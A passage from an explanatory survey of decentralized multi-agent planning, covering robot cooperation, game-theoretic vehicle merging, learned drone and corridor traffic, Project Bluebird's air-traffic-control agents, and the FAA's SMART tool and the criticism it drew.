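These robots often have better information than the agents in Dec-Tiger. A motion-capture system gives each lifting robot the object's position. The factory robots make their own decisions but depend on Wi-Fi to share their positions. In *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), an external sensor gives two humanoid robots the position of the box they carry. The drones in *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement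 Learning* (2025) exchange no messages, but they all observe the load, so each can infer something about the others from how it moves. They tracked target positions about as well as the best centralized controller. When all the robots can observe the shared object, they rarely have to guess what their partners believe, which is the main difficulty in a Dec-POMDP.

### Planning continuous motion as a game

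Robots can also plan continuous motion without training if they are given a model of how each vehicle moves and what each driver wants to avoid. A computer then looks for an equilibrium while the vehicles are moving. *MPOGames* (So, Drews and colleagues, 2022) presents one such planner, which handles uncertainty about what the other driver intends and was tested on one-tenth-scale model cars.

Two cars approaching a merge have two sensible outcomes, one for each car going first, and both are equilibria. Each car can see the other's position and speed, but not which outcome the other driver has in mind. The method works as follows:

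1. Find several equilibria. Near each one, treat the cars' motion as linear and their costs as quadratic, which makes the equilibrium quick to compute.
2. Keep a belief about which equilibrium the other driver is following, and update it with Bayes' rule as the other car moves.
3. Choose the control with the lowest expected cost under this belief, using QMDP to estimate later costs.

In a small example, one player wants to reach either −1 or +1 on a line, with a slight preference for +1, and a second player, the follower, wants to stay close to the first. A planner that considers only the likelier equilibrium sends the follower to about +0.55. The new planner gives the two equilibria probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 and keeps the follower near 0, close to the exact solution of 0.01.

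In the simulated merge, planners that considered a single equilibrium did well if the other car followed the same one. If not, the cars either collided or both stopped to let the other go first. A planner that inferred the other driver's intention but acted only on the most likely one merged safely when there was no noise. However, it commits fully to one intention even when two are almost equally likely, whereas the method of So and colleagues accounts for both.

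The planner is fast because it makes several approximations. It considers only the equilibria it has found. It assumes that the other drivers have settled on one of these and mistakenly believe that everyone knows which, which avoids an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. It also uses QMDP, which assigns no value to gathering information, so it won't edge forward just to see whether the other car brakes.

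The hidden information is also much simpler than in Becker and Sunberg's game of tag, where neither player knows exactly where the other is. The planner only has to track the probabilities of a few intentions, so it can keep updating its plan as the cars move.

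## Air traffic control

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart while getting each one where it needs to go. As in a POSG, the future is uncertain, there are many choices, and information is spread among people in different places. Unlike the standard test problems, air traffic control also requires that the worst outcome almost never happen.

### The controller's decisions

Authorities divide airspace into sectors. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers issue instructions that pilots must follow, and agree with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. On the British training course that the paper describes, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

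The hidden state includes the wind, the weight of each aircraft and how quickly its pilot will respond. The observations are mainly radar positions, which British systems refresh every six seconds. The actions are instructions to turn, climb, descend or change speed. With headings in steps of 5° and 20 possible flight levels, a controller has 92 possible instructions for one aircraft, excluding speed changes. Adding the option of saying nothing gives 8,649 combinations for two aircraft and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for ten.

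| | Dec-Tiger | Mars rovers | One sector between airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | 2 agents | 2 agents | A dozen or more aircraft in a busy sector |
| Actions | 3 per agent | 6 per agent | At least 93 per aircraft |
| Observations | 2 per agent | 8 per agent | Position, height and speed of every aircraft |
| Length | 100 steps in long tests | 100 steps in long tests | 300 radar updates in half an hour |

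The tolerated failure rates differ even more. In the optimal three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, at least one agent opens the tiger's door in 4.4% of games. The International Civil Aviation Organization's target for new systems that manage traffic between airports is at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension of separation.

### Why average reward suits rare accidents badly

Suppose a shortcut saves one point per flight hour but adds 5 fatal accidents per billion hours. A planner that maximises average reward will take it unless the penalty for an accident exceeds 200 million points. With a penalty that large, small errors in the estimated probability of an accident matter more than everything else in the reward.

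A learning algorithm learns only from what happens in its simulator. At the target accident rate, a million simulated flight hours have about a 0.5% chance of containing even one accident. Researchers therefore usually penalise aircraft for coming too close to each other, which happens much more often than accidents.

Testing is just as difficult. After N hours without an accident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/N per hour. Confirming the target rate with the same confidence would take 600 million accident-free hours.

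Controllers learn to issue instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they never issued another one. This standard doesn't depend on estimating very small probabilities, and an instructor can check each decision against it without waiting for something to go wrong. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier learning method for penalising only actual losses of separation. This reward doesn't penalise plans that work only because the controller steps in at the last moment.

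### Learned traffic in corridors

Some researchers expect autonomous aircraft to become too numerous to manage centrally, and propose organising them into narrow corridors. *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan, 2026) models this traffic as a Dec-POMDP. Once a second, each aircraft chooses how sharply to turn and how much to speed up or slow down. It observes its own motion, its two nearest neighbours and the next corridor on its route, but not other aircraft's plans or the rest of the network.

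The shared reward encourages aircraft to follow their corridors and reach their goals. It penalises them for flying within 150 metres of each other, more heavily if they are closing in. Aloor and colleagues trained one policy for all the aircraft, with five of them in a single corridor. They then ran it without further training on larger networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 aircraft. The table gives the range of results across these fleet sizes:

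| Network | Corridors | Share of time too close | Flights completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merge | 3 | 1.3–1.8% | 90–99% |
| Two merges in a row | 5 | 4.6–5.8% | 88–96% |
| Split, then merge | 6 | 0.5–1.0% | 98–99% |
| Combined network | 18 | 3.3–4.2% | 97–99% |

On the longest routes of the combined network, 3.3% of the flight time is about five seconds. Aloor and colleagues write that aircraft need a safety intervention less than 5% of the time even in congested, complex networks, but in the double merge with 30 or 40 aircraft, they need one more often than that. The results for 40 aircraft come from only 10 runs, compared with 50 for the smaller fleets.

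Aloor and colleagues compare the flow of traffic with an upper bound and test no competing method. The bound is the rate at which aircraft would leave the combined network if all of them flew at top speed without conflicts. The learned policy peaked at about 14 aircraft a minute, against a bound of 15. This is good evidence that the policy doesn't cause traffic jams, but little evidence that it is safe, because a policy that let aircraft fly too close together could also come near the bound.

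Aloor and colleagues intend the policy to work alongside a separate system that takes over when a collision threatens. They counted how often such a system would be needed but did not include one in their tests. They simulated all the flights in two dimensions, without wind, lost communication or position errors.

### Two drone fleets that train separately

Delivery companies are unlikely to share their control software, so their drones may have to avoid others whose policies they don't know. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulate two fleets of ten drones over a suburb of Dallas. The fleets' routes merge at two points and cross at a third. Every three seconds, each drone slows down, speeds up or holds its speed.

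The drones broadcast their positions and speeds. Each fleet trains a single policy for its own drones and doesn't share policies or training data with other fleets. This is a POSG as defined here, because each drone has its own reward and the rewards are neither identical nor opposed.

A drone loses 1 point if it comes within 100 metres of another, which ends both flights. Between 100 and 500 metres it loses a smaller amount at each step. At 300 metres this is 0.05 points, so a drone that stays at that distance for a minute loses as much as it would in a near-collision. Running out of time also loses it 1 point. These penalties help the algorithm learn, but they don't reflect how serious a collision is.

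Sharifi and colleagues compare the learned policies with hand-written rules, which they strengthened to make the comparison fair. The table gives averages from 300 test episodes. In the first three rows, one fleet has faster drones with longer-range sensors, and in the last three, both fleets have them.

| Drones | Policies | Near-collisions per episode | Flights completed, out of 20 | Average reward (×10³) |
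|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Both rule-based | 0.77 | 18.53 | −3.15 |
| Different | Both learned | 0.22 | 19.55 | −1.41 |
| Different | One learned, one rule-based | 0.006 | 19.98 | −1.76 |
| Same | Both rule-based | 0.53 | 19.42 | −3.27 |
| Same | Both learned | 0.30 | 19.79 | −0.80 |
| Same | One learned, one rule-based | 0.14 | 19.90 | −1.87 |

With different drones, pairing a learned fleet with a rule-based one instead of another learned fleet reduced near-collisions from 0.22 to 0.006 per episode, and both fleets finished sooner. But the average reward was lower, which Sharifi and colleagues attribute to inefficient speed changes by the rule-based drones. A developer choosing by average reward would therefore pick the pairing with about 37 times as many near-collisions.

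A likely reason for the better safety is that the rule-based fleet doesn't change during training. The learning fleet is then close to computing a best response, as in JESP, whereas two learning fleets each have to adapt to the other's changing policy.

Sharifi and colleagues say that the two learned policies reach an equilibrium. Their evidence is that the rewards stopped rising during training. To test for an equilibrium, they would have to freeze one fleet's policy and check whether the other could gain by retraining against it.

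They also conclude that the outcome favours the fleet with better drones, whose flights averaged 7.2 minutes, against 8.9 for the other fleet. But the routes are equally long, and flying them at top speed in an empty sky would take the better drones 3.8 minutes and the others 5.7. Most of the difference could therefore come from the drones' speed.

Even 0.006 near-collisions per episode means about two in 300 episodes, or roughly 700 flight hours. A near-collision isn't a collision, but this rate is still far above a few accidents per billion flight hours.

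### The British trials

Project Bluebird's agents do more of a controller's job. NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control, runs the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project's simulator, BluebirdDT, is a "digital twin", a software copy of British airspace and its traffic.

Carvell, Thomas and their co-authors tested two agents on an adapted version of NATS's five-month basic course for trainees. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers and from training material. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights, and improves these paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best solutions found so far. Neither agent uses reinforcement learning.

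The assessment worked as follows:

1. The developers could use about 30 practice exercises, but the test exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees.
2. Each agent controlled traffic in three simulated exercises of 30 minutes each, in a fictional sector.
3. An instructor watched each run and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, with written reasons.
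4. A certified assessor read all the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every one.

| Agent and date of test | Skills that passed | Skills that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

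Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules in response to the assessors' comments, for example to detect conflicts earlier. The second round apparently used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar traffic.

The safety grade reflects how safely an agent controls aircraft, not only whether it avoids accidents. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance in the exercises that the assessors' safety comments describe, so a measure that counted only losses of separation would have given both a perfect score. The assessors still criticized Hawk for one unsafe instruction and for six failures to ensure separation, in which the aircraft stayed apart but might not have if something had gone wrong.

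Human grading is less consistent than a formula. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked the runs identically. They agreed about as much when scoring agents as when scoring human trainees.

The test also leaves out parts of the job. The agents send instructions directly to the simulator instead of talking to pilots, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance. The course is only the start of a controller's training.

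### One planner for the whole sector

In Hawk and Falcon, one central program sees all the traffic and chooses every instruction, so the aircraft are not separate agents with private observations. The action-stacking work uses reinforcement learning, but it also has a single central policy, and it covers only one or two aircraft so far. The policy is trained with small adjustments, such as 10° turns, and a penalty for frequent instructions. In use, a separate step combines a burst of small turns into one instruction. With five basic actions, the policy performed about as well as one trained with 37.

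A third agent, Mallard, deals with uncertainty more directly. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. This replaces the 72 possible headings with a choice of lanes. Every few seconds, Mallard is meant to:

1. Give each aircraft the most efficient plan, ignoring the others.
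2. Simulate up to an hour of traffic under normal conditions, varied winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of communication.
3. If two aircraft come too close in any simulation, try a standard solution, such as moving them to different lanes, and simulate the whole sector again.
4. If this creates a new conflict, fix that one too, or go back and try another solution.
5. Issue instructions only once a plan keeps all the aircraft apart in every simulation.

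This requires a plan to be safe in every tested scenario instead of judging it on its average. The requirement is only as strong as the set of scenarios, so a plan that passes 100 randomly chosen ones could still have about a 3% chance of failure. The lost-communication check has less of this weakness because it deliberately tests for a specific failure, much as instructors do. So far, Kent and colleagues have reviewed the design with controllers and tested it in simplified situations.

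### The US planning tool

None of these agents controls real traffic. Carvell, Thomas and their co-authors report that existing tools predict flight paths and warn controllers about possible conflicts, but do not suggest how to resolve them.

On September 21, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool, the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system (SMART), to predict congestion and recommend changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The FAA started with limited use around Washington and plans to extend it nationwide.

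FAA staff must review SMART's recommendations, and the tool doesn't direct aircraft. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that officials at the FAA's command center in Virginia pass the recommendations on to controllers at three Washington-area airports and elsewhere, and that the controllers can ignore them. The FAA's one-page *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a planning layer and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

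Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, asked the FAA to suspend the tool on the day it launched. He said controllers had received no training and nobody had consulted them (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). The FAA replied that staff review every recommendation. By October 2, Beyer said a conversation with the agency's head had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

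Other members of Congress were not satisfied. An October 9 letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) says that its signatories had seen no reports of safety testing, and that frontline workers had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. It also questions the choice of Washington, where a passenger plane and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that House Democrats were still asking for details of testing, training and oversight in late November. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) cites critics who say that the $875 million programme won't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control.

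A bad recommendation from SMART is less dangerous than a bad instruction to a pilot, because controllers still separate the aircraft afterwards. But it could send more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle. Human reviewers can guard against this only if they have the time and training to spot bad recommendations, so the critics' questions about training matter for safety.

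### What central control removes and what it leaves

Within one sector, aircraft share radar and a single controller, so none has to act on a private history, which is the main difficulty in a Dec-POMDP. As with free communication, this lowers the complexity from NEXP to PSPACE, or to P if the radar reveals everything relevant.

The number of joint instructions still grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. Mallard therefore resolves conflicts two aircraft at a time and then checks the whole sector, which doesn't guarantee the most efficient plan. Sharing information also can't remove uncertainty about wind and pilot responses, because nobody knows them in advance.

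Some information remains private because each sector has its own controller, who can't see everything the others see. Agreements at the sector boundaries limit how much neighbouring controllers need to know about each other's traffic. This resembles Allen and Zilberstein's models, in which agents interact only through certain events and the problem becomes easier to solve when such dependencies are few. The NATS test doesn't measure how well an agent negotiates these agreements. A pilot whose radio fails also becomes a separate decision-maker again, so a plan has to remain safe without further instructions.

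Shared data can't remove conflicting interests. According to the FAA's description of SMART, airlines and the agency often plan with different data and on different timelines. The tool gives them a shared view, but each airline still has its own reasons to prefer one departure time over another. Drone companies can likewise broadcast every drone's position while keeping their policies secret, so a drone may have another's exact position but be unable to predict whether it will give way.

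Aloor and colleagues argue that central management will not keep up as the number of autonomous aircraft grows, because communication becomes a bottleneck and a single failure could stop the whole system. In their approach, each aircraft makes its own decisions without exchanging plans, which reintroduces the private information that a central controller removes.
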